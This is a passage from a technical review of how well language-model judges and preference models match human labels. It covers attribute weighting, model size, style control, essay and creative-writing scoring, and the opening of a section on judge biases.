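If judges often agree about the attributes, different weights could explain why they choose different winners. To check that the fitted weights were more than noise, Cao and colleagues split the data in half and fitted each judge twice. The two sets of weights matched closely, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 for every judge. The weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. If all the judges had shared one true set of weights, estimation error alone would have reduced that correlation to about 0.94.

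The weights could also differ because each judge's weights were fitted using its own attribute judgements. When the researchers refitted the weights using the majority's judgements instead, the average correlation between judges was 0.58, so the differences remained. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following the instruction than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

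Different weights explain only part of the disagreement, though. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges both had stable answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. With at least 40 shared attributes and no conflict, the figure fell to 7.5%. Some of the remaining disagreement at 20 attributes may therefore come from differences on attributes that the comparison missed. However, the stricter requirement also selects pairs with more obvious differences, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement the missed attributes explain.

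Another test points towards the first step, judging the attributes. The fitted model reproduced 82.2% of a judge's choices from its own attribute judgements and weights. Substituting another judge's weights lowered this to 79.9%, while substituting another judge's attribute judgements lowered it to 73.9%. The comparison is uneven, because the first substitution changes 87 numbers and the second changes the judgements on every pair. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that weights matter more than attribute judgements.

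### Weighing across the sizes of Qwen3.5

Cao and colleagues then fitted a new set of weights for each source, this time to predict the reference labels instead of the judge's own choices. They call this reweighting. It leaves the model and its attribute judgements unchanged, so it shows how much of a judge's error comes from the way it combines them. It also offers a way to separate the two steps at different model sizes. The table gives average accuracy on the 11 sources with preference labels, where the largest Qwen3.5 models had fallen behind the 27-billion-parameter one:

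| Total parameters | Judge's own verdict | Reweighted attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 47.9% | 57.2% |
| 2B | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| 4B | 60.1% | 66.8% |
| 9B | 62.7% | 69.0% |
| 27B | 66.8% | 70.9% |
| 122B | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| 397B | 64.5% | 71.6% |

Fitting the attribute weights to the labels removes the decline after 27 billion parameters. The two largest models judged the attributes at least as well as the 27-billion model, but combined them into overall verdicts that matched these labels less well. Going from 27 to 397 billion parameters still adds only 0.6 points.

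Fitting both models' attribute weights to the same labels narrowed the 27-billion-parameter model's lead over the 4-billion-parameter model from 6.7 points to 4.1. Most of the lead remained, which suggests that the larger model's attribute judgements carry more information about which response is labelled as better.

The weights that models give to separate qualities also seem to stabilise as size increases. When Cao and colleagues fitted every judge to the same majority judgements, the judges with 27, 122 and 397 billion parameters had the same three attributes with the largest positive weights: calibration (how well stated confidence fits the evidence), strategy quality and instruction adherence. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, the top three were final-answer correctness, calibration and internal consistency. Many of the attributes overlap, so the exact order means little. The 0.8-billion-parameter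 judge showed hardly any weighing to describe, because the fitted model predicted only 55.9% of its choices, compared with 69% to 85% for the other judges.

### Labels compared with parameters

Across all 21 judges and 17 sources, reweighting raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. A large part of the gain comes from one benchmark, RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 65% to 94%. The researchers had sampled only RM-Bench pairs in which the correct response was plain and the wrong one more elaborate, so the new weights could score highly there by favouring plainness. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 4.0 points.

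Reweighting can also make verdicts worse. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise correct answers, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 81.2% to 66.2% and Kimi-K3 from 93.5% to 80.5%. A judge that works out the right answer can base its verdict on that alone, whereas a weighted sum mixes correctness with dozens of other attributes. The small sample may have contributed to the drop, since JudgeBench supplied only 463 pairs for fitting 87 weights and 154 for testing them.

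Cao and colleagues also tried two other ways of adapting a judge. One was fine-tuning on the labels with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. The other was a rubric, a list of criteria in the prompt, for which they chose the six attributes with the largest fitted weights for that source. All the methods faced the same test pairs:

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
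|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Reweighting, 32 labels per source | 66.0% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per source | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Rubric with six criteria | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
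| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |

With 256 labels per source, or 4,352 in total, reweighting raised the 9-billion-parameter model to the level of the unadapted 27-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuned on all 35,156 labels, the 4-billion-parameter model did about as well as the unadapted Kimi-K3, which has 700 times as many parameters. They scored 72.9% and 72.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and the researchers ran each fine-tuning only once.

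These comparisons are uneven because only the small models had learned from examples what each source rewards, with separate training or weights for each of the 17 sources. The larger models were prompted only to choose the better response, without being told whether a given set of labels favoured brevity, detail or something else. Much of the small models' gain came from information about the labels, so it is weak evidence of their general skill as judges.

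Giving the larger model the same information restores its lead. With 256 labels per source, the reweighted 27-billion-parameter model led the reweighted 9-billion one by 1.7 points. Fine-tuning on all the labels narrowed the gap between the 4-billion and 27-billion models from 7.0 points to 2.7. Some of the 4-billion model's improvement from reweighting came from avoiding ties and unreadable verdicts. Reweighting raised its accuracy on one collection of summaries from 33.7%, far below chance, to 61.1%. That source accounts for 2.3 of the 5.7 points the model gained from reweighting with all labels.

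Full reweighting takes 174 calls for each pair of texts, because the model is asked about 87 attributes with the texts in both orders. If the calls are of similar length and the software does not reuse work between them, running the 9-billion-parameter model this way takes about 58 times as much computation as asking the 27-billion-parameter model once. Using six attributes takes 12 calls and about four times the computation of that single call. With all the labels, six attributes gave nearly the same accuracy as 87 (70.9% against 71.6%). A fine-tuned model needs only one call, so it is the option that can save money at scale.

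Fine-tuning did badly with few labels, perhaps because a label shows only which response should win, not whether the model misjudged an attribute or gave it the wrong weight. Reweighting takes the attribute judgements as given and learns only the weights. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better than reweighting for the three Qwen3.5 models, possibly because it can learn to weigh attributes differently for different questions, but reweighting did better for Llama-4-Scout.

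The rubric made all four models more accurate, and the 27-billion-parameter model did as well with it as with reweighting on the same six attributes. The researchers also measured whether the rubric brought a judge's weights closer to those fitted to the labels, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two sets of weights have the same proportions. Similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.74 for the 9-billion model and from 0.51 to 0.72 for the 27-billion model, but fell from 0.59 to 0.54 for the 4-billion model. The 4-billion model thus became more accurate even though its weights moved further from the fitted ones, which suggests that naming criteria in the prompt is a less dependable way to steer a small judge.

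### Choosing weights for a rubric

The same problem arises when a judge checks a single response against a list of criteria. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual score as a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k(y)$$

where $v_k(y)$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights add up to 1. Most existing judges of this kind set every weight to $1/K$, so a trivial criterion counts as much as an essential one.

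Evidence on whether better weights help is mixed. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had a language model compare the importance of criteria two at a time, and weights derived from those comparisons raised pairwise accuracy by up to 5.79% over equal weights. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdicts fixed, varied only the way of combining them, and found no consistent improvement. It concluded that the design of the criteria matters more.

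*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) may help to explain the difference. Using a benchmark's own importance ratings as weights reduced accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two, while weights learned from training data improved it in nine. Stated importance is evidently a poor guide to the best weight, perhaps because a judge's verdicts on an important criterion may be unreliable. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge also raised the share of exactly correct rankings, from 75.3% to 84.9% on one benchmark and from 14.9% to 37.0% on another. The two models differ in developer and generation as well as size, but the result shows how much rankings can improve when each criterion is judged more accurately.

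### Why no fixed weights fit every dataset

The drawback of learning weights separately for each source is that the user must know which standard applies. A single set of weights would be simpler, but labels from different sources conflict. In Nectar, a collection of preferences from AI systems, choosing the more verbose response matches the label 79% of the time, and choosing the more concise one matches it 34% of the time. In PPE Best-of-K, a set of benchmark-labelled pairs that includes tests of correctness, the figures are 27% and 78%.

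If two responses differ only in length, a positive weight on verbosity makes the judge choose the longer one, which would tend to match the labels in Nectar but not those in PPE Best-of-K. A negative weight does the opposite, and a weight of zero leaves the judge to guess on both datasets. If two datasets attach opposite labels to the same attribute differences, no formula based on those attributes can match both, however many parameters the judge has.

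Real pairs rarely differ in only one respect. Longer responses in PPE Best-of-K might lose because more of them are wrong, in which case a heavy weight on correctness could serve both datasets fairly well. Cao and colleagues note that the figures reflect how each dataset's pairs were built as well as what its labels reward. Choosing the response judged more correct did better than chance in all 17 sources, so they share some preference for correctness. But correctness can't decide between two responses when both are correct, or when the judge cannot tell which one is.

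Other collections show similar conflicts. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted linear models to two sets of human preferences. The largest positive weight was on educational content in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and on conveying surprise in SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three collections of human feedback and found that two appeared to favour politer responses, but votes from public chatbot arenas did not.

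### Scoring essays trait by trait

Teachers often want separate judgements as well as an overall verdict, because a single grade doesn't tell a student what to improve. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Scores*, tested trait-by-trait scoring on 1,783 essays by American eighth-graders about the effects of computers on people. Human raters had scored five traits of each essay on a six-point scale, which the researchers reduced to weak, fair and strong. Each prompt covered one trait and included a definition, a description and example essay for every level, and a request to justify the score.

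The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of essays that the judge puts at level $i$ and the human raters at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Calling a strong essay weak therefore costs four times as much as calling it fair. The table compares Ministral-3 8B, the best of the small open-weight models in the study, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1:

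| Trait | Ministral-3 8B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and content | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Organisation | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Word choice | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Conventions (spelling, grammar, punctuation) | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Only the difference in sentence fluency was statistically significant. The averages come from three runs, and Ministral's word-choice score varied a lot between them, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage for GPT-5.1 in word choice. Both traits on which GPT-5.1 scored higher concern fine points of style. It showed no sign of a gain on content and organisation, where one might expect a much larger model to benefit from better reasoning.

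This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models come from different developers and GPT-5.1's parameter count is an unofficial estimate. Favero and colleagues assume it is at least a hundred times Ministral's. Differences among the small models were just as large. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.09 on content, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.22. A model trained on the human scores beat every prompted judge on all five traits.

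For a same-family test, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on almost 40,000 essays. One dataset asked for a single overall score and the other two for separate traits. They tried a short prompt that only named the traits or the scale and a long one with the full scoring guide. These are the better of the two results, again in quadratic weighted kappa:

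| Dataset | What the judge scores | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall quality | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Agreement rose clearly from 8 to 70 billion parameters, then fell at 405 billion. The drop was largest on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by people learning English. The 405-billion model marked those essays about one point too low on a five-point scale, while the 70-billion model marked them about two-thirds of a point too low. Weighted kappa drops when a model is uniformly harsh, so the larger model may have ranked the essays better than its kappa suggests.

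The models were harsh mainly on particular traits. On ELLIPSE, the 70-billion-parameter model was almost unbiased on cohesion, with a kappa of 0.57, but marked grammar a full point too low, with a kappa of 0.20. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive faulty grammar if the message is clear. They also point out that their prompts did not mention the writers' age or language background, so the models may have applied native-speaker standards. If so, the models and the raters were using different standards, and adding parameters would not correct that.

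A few human scores can correct an overall bias of this kind. Sunkavalli found that 12 judges correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Subtracting each judge's average bias, measured on ten human-scored essays, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167. Using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. Most of the error remains because judges and human raters still disagree about individual essays.

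## Style in the training labels and judgements of taste

When a judge and the human raters apply different standards, as they probably did to learners' grammar, extra parameters help only if larger models come closer to the raters' standard. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied when that happens. They trained preference models instead of prompting judges, so their study shows what models of different sizes can learn about people's preferences from labels, which a prompted judge never sees.

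### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen Team and Fudan University, collected answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave them about 15 million pairs. In a smaller trial, the vote margin made little difference. A model trained on pairs one or two votes apart agreed with human preferences 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart.

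The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on a single pass through the pairs. They replaced each model's last layer with one that outputs a score $r$, and adjusted the model to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

The loss is 0.69 when both texts get the same score, 0.13 when the preferred text scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Confident mistakes add the most loss, so a model's average loss can rise even if it makes no more mistakes than before.

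During training, the researchers measured this loss on 12 test sets from other sources:

| Kind of test | What decides the label | What happened as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | A planted flaw, such as a false fact or a well-written response that is off topic | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | A checkable result in maths, code, knowledge or instruction following | 1.5B improved on none, 7B on some, 72B on all |
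| Subjective (3 sets) | Votes on Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators, or GPT-4's preferences | Loss soon stopped falling or rose, with little difference between 7B and 72B |

On the objective tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly at judging simple programs and instruction following, but its loss rose on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Only the largest model improved on all the tests. All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blame for many apparent leaps in ability, can't explain this because the loss gives partial credit. Three model sizes are too few to show whether the change between 7 and 72 billion parameters is sudden or gradual.

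### Taking style out of the comparison

The flat subjective results could mean that larger models are no better at recognising what people like. Wang and colleagues suspected another cause, that the labels partly reward style. To test this, they measured four features of each response: its length in tokens and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. If feature $k$ has the value $a_k$ in response A and $b_k$ in response B, the style difference is

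$$Z_k = \frac{a_k - b_k}{a_k + b_k}$$

The researchers rescaled these differences to make the features comparable, then combined them with $D$, the preference model's score for A minus its score for B:

$$R = \alpha D + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \beta_k Z_k$$

They used style control, choosing the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta_k$ so that $\sigma(R)$ predicted the labels as well as possible. This method gives every preference model the style bonus that best suits the test set, then compares how much each model's own scores add.

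Suppose that response A has 300 tokens, response B has 100, and neither has any formatting. The length difference is 200/400, or 0.5 before rescaling. A preference model scores B higher by 0.4, so $D = -0.4$, which alone gives A a 40% chance of being the preferred response. If voters on this test set like long responses, the fitted weights might be 1 for the score and 2 for length. Then $R = -0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6$, which gives A a 65% chance. The separate weight for length keeps the voters' preference for long responses from counting against the preference model.

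Style control made little difference to the labels from trained annotators, who had followed guidelines and had their work checked, but a large difference to the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's preferences. This larger effect grew with both training data and model size. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on all the subjective sets except GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. Part of the apparent limit on the benefit of size therefore came from the labels.

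Even after the correction for style, more training data did not improve results on the subjective tests, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Their method corrects only for length and formatting, and it treats all the benefit of length as style, although a longer answer may also be more complete. Some labels are also wrong. One Chatbot Arena user asked whether $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ whenever $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$, and voted for a response that offered a supposed proof. The other response gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The trained preference model chose the counterexample, which counted as an error.

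Longer answers tend to get more votes on StackExchange, but the models' choices followed length even more closely than the votes did. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer and on 57% of pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. More data and more parameters both tended to weaken the link between length and the model's choices, which improves accuracy on StackExchange but lowers scores wherever the labels favour length more strongly.

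Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they used the preference models to pick responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each question, a preference model chose one, and prompted judges rated the choices on two benchmarks, Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval. The chosen responses became shorter as training went on, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion model. On Arena Hard, whose prompt calls for concise responses, the larger model's choices scored clearly higher and kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. Alpaca Eval's prompt calls only for the best output from a human perspective. Its scores followed length so closely that the two models were hard to tell apart without correcting for length, and the larger model's results peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

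### More parameters or different labels

The researchers also trained preference models directly on three existing collections of preference labels, skipping the forum stage. This allows a comparison between a larger model and different labels. The table shows accuracy after style control:

| Training labels | Human preference, 7B | Human preference, 72B | Knowledge questions, 7B | Knowledge questions, 72B |
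|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 63.3% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 63.2% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.0% | 79.0% |

The human-preference column uses Chatbot Arena votes, and the knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With the RLHFlow labels, ten times as many parameters added about 2 points on human preference and 11 on knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on RLHFlow matched human preferences better than the 72-billion-parameter model trained on either of the other collections. On knowledge, the larger model scored higher whichever labels it was trained on. RLHFlow differs from the other collections in both content and size, so the comparison does not show which difference made its labels more useful.

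The benefit of size varied among tasks with checkable answers. With RLHFlow labels, the larger model gained 11 points on the maths pairs in RM-Bench but only 0.4 points on a different set of maths pairs.

Adding the forum stage before training on HelpSteer2 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on human preference to 64.9%, level with the 72-billion-parameter model trained without that stage. In a separate trial, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from one site gave an accuracy of 55.1% with Reddit, 60.2% with Quora and 62.8% with StackExchange. That 7.7-point range is almost four times the gain from using the larger model, although much of it comes from Reddit's poor result. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site alone gave 62.9%, so the subject of the discussions seems to matter less than how a community votes.

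A high parameter count also does little to guarantee a high score on human preference. Of two existing preference models that the researchers used to filter their data, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 63.7% and Athene-70B, from another developer, scored 66.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on two million StackExchange pairs reached 63.1%. The gap between the Qwen model and the small one was wider on the objective tests, where they scored 72.8% and 63.2%.

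Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on the forum pairs where the Qwen preference model disagreed with the voters. It matched human preferences about 38% of the time, so reversing its choices would have made it right about 62% of the time. The researchers argue that these votes express real but different preferences and should stay in the training data. The result doesn't settle whether the preferences are real, because training on pairs chosen for contradicting one preference model would teach a new model to contradict it, whether the votes reflected taste or error.

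### Creative writing with the errors removed

Chatbot Arena votes mix correctness, style and taste. To isolate taste, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026). The benchmark, first released in 2025, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, covering 51 kinds of writing in eight genres, from poetry and scripts to speeches and product reviews. One task is to write a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, which the family now uses as a cupboard.

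Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automated screen removed about 15% of the responses, which had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the task. Eleven expert annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

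This leaves a judge little to gain from spotting errors, but it only partly removes length as a cue. In English, the preferred texts have a median of 962 words and a mean of 1,450, against 792 and 840 for the others, so a judge that favoured longer texts would probably do somewhat better than chance. The annotators' guidelines also covered structure, accuracy and following the task, so a preferred text may be better in those respects as well as more creative.

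The 14 prompted judges, all released by 2025, averaged 53.9% across the two languages. Four conventional preference models averaged 52.7%. Ying and colleagues describe both figures as indistinguishable from chance, but individual results varied widely:

| Evaluator | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
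| Claude 4 Opus | Prompted judge, reasoning | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted judge, reasoning | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Prompted judge | 46.4% | 50.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Preference model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Preference model | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Fine-tuned judge, reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuned judge, reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
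| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned judge, reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

With 1,200 pairs, random guessing would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of trials. The best prompted judges scored well above that range, so some models of that generation had learned a useful part of the annotators' taste without training for the task.

The paper's abstract and discussion give different impressions of how much reasoning helps. According to the abstract, fine-tuned judges that write out their reasoning reach 81.8%, which suggests that judging taste may require it. But that is one model's score in one language, and the three such models average 64.6% over both languages. According to the discussion, the best reward model tested in both languages reached only 62.5%, but in the paper's results RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B averages about 78%. The discussion also includes a warning that explicit reasoning doesn't solve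 every problem, but the evidence for this comes from prompted judges, among which Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy ($r = 0.08$).

Neither passage justifies a general conclusion about reasoning. Two of the fine-tuned judges have 7 billion parameters and reason before answering, yet they differ by 25 points in English. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, another reasoning evaluator of that size, scores only 44.7% on the benchmark. The starting model and its training evidently matter a great deal.

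The claim about size is weaker still. Ying and colleagues conclude from the two Skywork preference models that 27-billion-parameter models show no consistent improvement over 8-billion ones. But one Skywork model started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other from Google's Gemma 2, so they differ in family as well as size. The 27-billion model's English results also match those of AceMath-7B, a preference model for maths, in seven of eight genres and in the average. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves the English score of one of these two models in doubt.

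The two RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen models provide the study's closest approximation to a same-family comparison. The 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 7-billion one, by 5.7 points in English and 12.3 in Chinese. The paper also reports that accuracy became more even across genres, citing a fall in the standard deviation from 9.8 to 5.5. However, 9.8 is the smaller model's figure for Chinese, and 5.5 is the larger model's figure for English. Within each language, the standard deviation fell slightly in English (7.2 to 5.5) and rose in Chinese (9.8 to 13.2).

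The variation between genres is partly noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the annotators' favourite in 80% of the English poetry pairs but only 35% of the English script pairs, and AceMath-7B did so in 18% of the Chinese poetry pairs. The reported percentages are consistent with about 25 English poetry pairs, 23 script pairs and 11 Chinese poetry pairs, so AceMath-7B's 18% would be two right out of 11. With 23 pairs, guessing can easily produce anything from 30% to 70%.

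### Consistent preferences that people do not share

Some judges scored too low to have been guessing. In Chinese, o3 chose the annotators' favourite only 42% of the time on 600 pairs, about four standard errors below chance. Unless many of its verdicts were unreadable, it must often have preferred the texts that the annotators liked less. The prompted judges seem to have shared a preference that the annotators did not have. On the English scripts, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%, and three agreed with the annotators on only about 4 of 23 pairs. Three of the trained evaluators scored 65% or more on the same scripts.

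Models have strong and repeatable preferences even when no option is better. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two invented city names. They presented each pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. The models chose the larger number 70–79% of the time, depending on the model. Four of the five chose names that start with a vowel over other names about three-quarters of the time. Small changes in wording strengthened or weakened such preferences, often for no obvious reason. Blumer and colleagues did not compare model sizes, but their results suggest that accuracy on taste labels can fall below chance because a judge with firm preferences scores well or badly depending on whether the annotators share them.

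The instruction training that makes a model usable as a judge can change those preferences in unhelpful ways. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah (2026) followed two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from raw text predictor to trained assistant, and had the model at each stage write short stories and judge pairs of them. The models' own stories became more predictable with training, but their preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by less than one percentage point. Their judgements were increasingly influenced by length and by the order in which the stories appeared. When asked which text was more creative, the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order, though they passed a competence check when asked which story was better.

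Asking a model to score separate qualities does not necessarily bring its judgements closer to readers'. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on nine of 11 aspects of creativity, and slightly favoured the AI stories on the other two, authenticity and elaboration. A prompted judge's scores differed significantly from theirs on all 11, in favour of the AI stories. Reweighting the judge's scores to match readers' overall preferences would have to compensate for this disagreement about the individual qualities.

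### Judging stories at different sizes

Better evidence on size comes from tests on LitBench, a collection of story pairs from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where the story with more votes counts as the better one. *LitBench* (2025) reported that small and open-weight prompted judges failed at this task, while some leading commercial models rivalled evaluators trained for it. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, provide figures for four sizes of Qwen3, before and after training on such pairs. They also tested the models on short Chinese greetings:

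| Model | Stories, before training | Stories, after training | Greetings, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.7% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.3% | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6% | 79.6% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 80.7% | 94.4% |

(The paper describes these scores as agreement with commercial judges, but LitBench's labels come from Reddit votes, and the same table scores several commercial models against them.)

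Before training, Qwen3's accuracy on stories rose by 19 points between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but by only 2 between 4 and 8 billion. This curve resembles those for general preference labels. The best commercial model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73.1%, about 4 points above Qwen3-8B. Size also seems to matter among the commercial models, since GPT-4.1 scored 70.2% and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 63.0%.

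These results favour larger models more than the main findings of WritingPreferenceBench do, possibly because the stories differ in more than taste. Reddit users post stories with clumsy sentences, mistakes and incoherent plots, and larger models are generally better at noticing such faults. WritingPreferenceBench removes many of these faults. Votes also depend on a post's popularity and when it was posted, an influence that LitBench's filters can reduce but not eliminate.

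Training on Reddit users' preferences mattered much more than size. The trained 0.6-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 8-billion one by 4 points, and training reduced the largest model's lead over the smallest from 21 points to 8. The untrained models apparently did worse in large part because they had not learned what these particular readers reward.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied how a judge's size affects a model that is learning to write. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on LitBench until it matched 79% of the vote labels, then treated its verdicts as the reference and trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate it. They then used each judge to train a writing model, which produced two stories at a time and learned to write more like the one the judge picked.

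Larger judges generally produced better writers, according to the 32-billion-parameter reference, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. With a 4-billion-parameter writer and judges that gave only a verdict, the writer's Elo rating peaked at 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. The curve the researchers fitted to eight such runs adds 136 Elo points for each doubling of the judge's size, which means the writer coached by the larger judge would win about 69% of comparisons with the writer coached by the smaller one.

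All of these gains, however, are in satisfying one learned reference, and the stories show how far that can be from good taste. At the peak of the run in which judge and writer both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories began with the same opening line. A reader of the whole collection would object to the line, though someone who sees one pair at a time might not. Raychev and colleagues warn that their ratings do not establish that the writing is better by human standards.

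Pooled votes are also limited because they combine the tastes of people who may disagree. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who had voted on a chatbot arena. The analysts fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of models for each voter. These rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, and for 57% of voters the correlation was close to zero or negative. Some of this is noise, since one person casts few votes, and rankings based on Elo ratings gave an average correlation of 0.43 for the same voters. Even at 0.43, a judge that reproduced the pooled ranking perfectly could still be a poor guide to what many individual voters prefer.

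## Length, formatting and the judge's own style

A judge can also choose a text for reasons unrelated to its quality or to readers' tastes. If someone adds a bold heading and a confident opening line to the tank problem reply that wrongly gave 100 litres, some judges will then choose it over a plain reply with the right answer. A judge may also favour a reply because it reads like the judge's own writing. This is called self-preference, the tendency of a judge to rate its own or its model family's output higher than the quality warrants. A larger model might be less swayed by presentation and yet favour its own writing more, so the two tendencies need separate tests.

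### Adding a feature to the worse response

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to measure how easily an irrelevant feature overturns a correct verdict. They took pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, sampled 500 pairs for each of 12 biases, and altered them:

| Bias | What the researchers changed |
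|---|---|
| Length, cited authorities, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone, concrete detail | A language model rewrote both responses, adding the feature to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one |
| Bandwagon | The prompt states that most people prefer the worse response |
| Superficial reflection | The words "wait, wait, wait" and "let me think about it" stand between the better response and the worse one that follows |
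| Position | The worse response moves from second place to first |
| Gender, race | The better response opens with a statement such as "I am a woman" |

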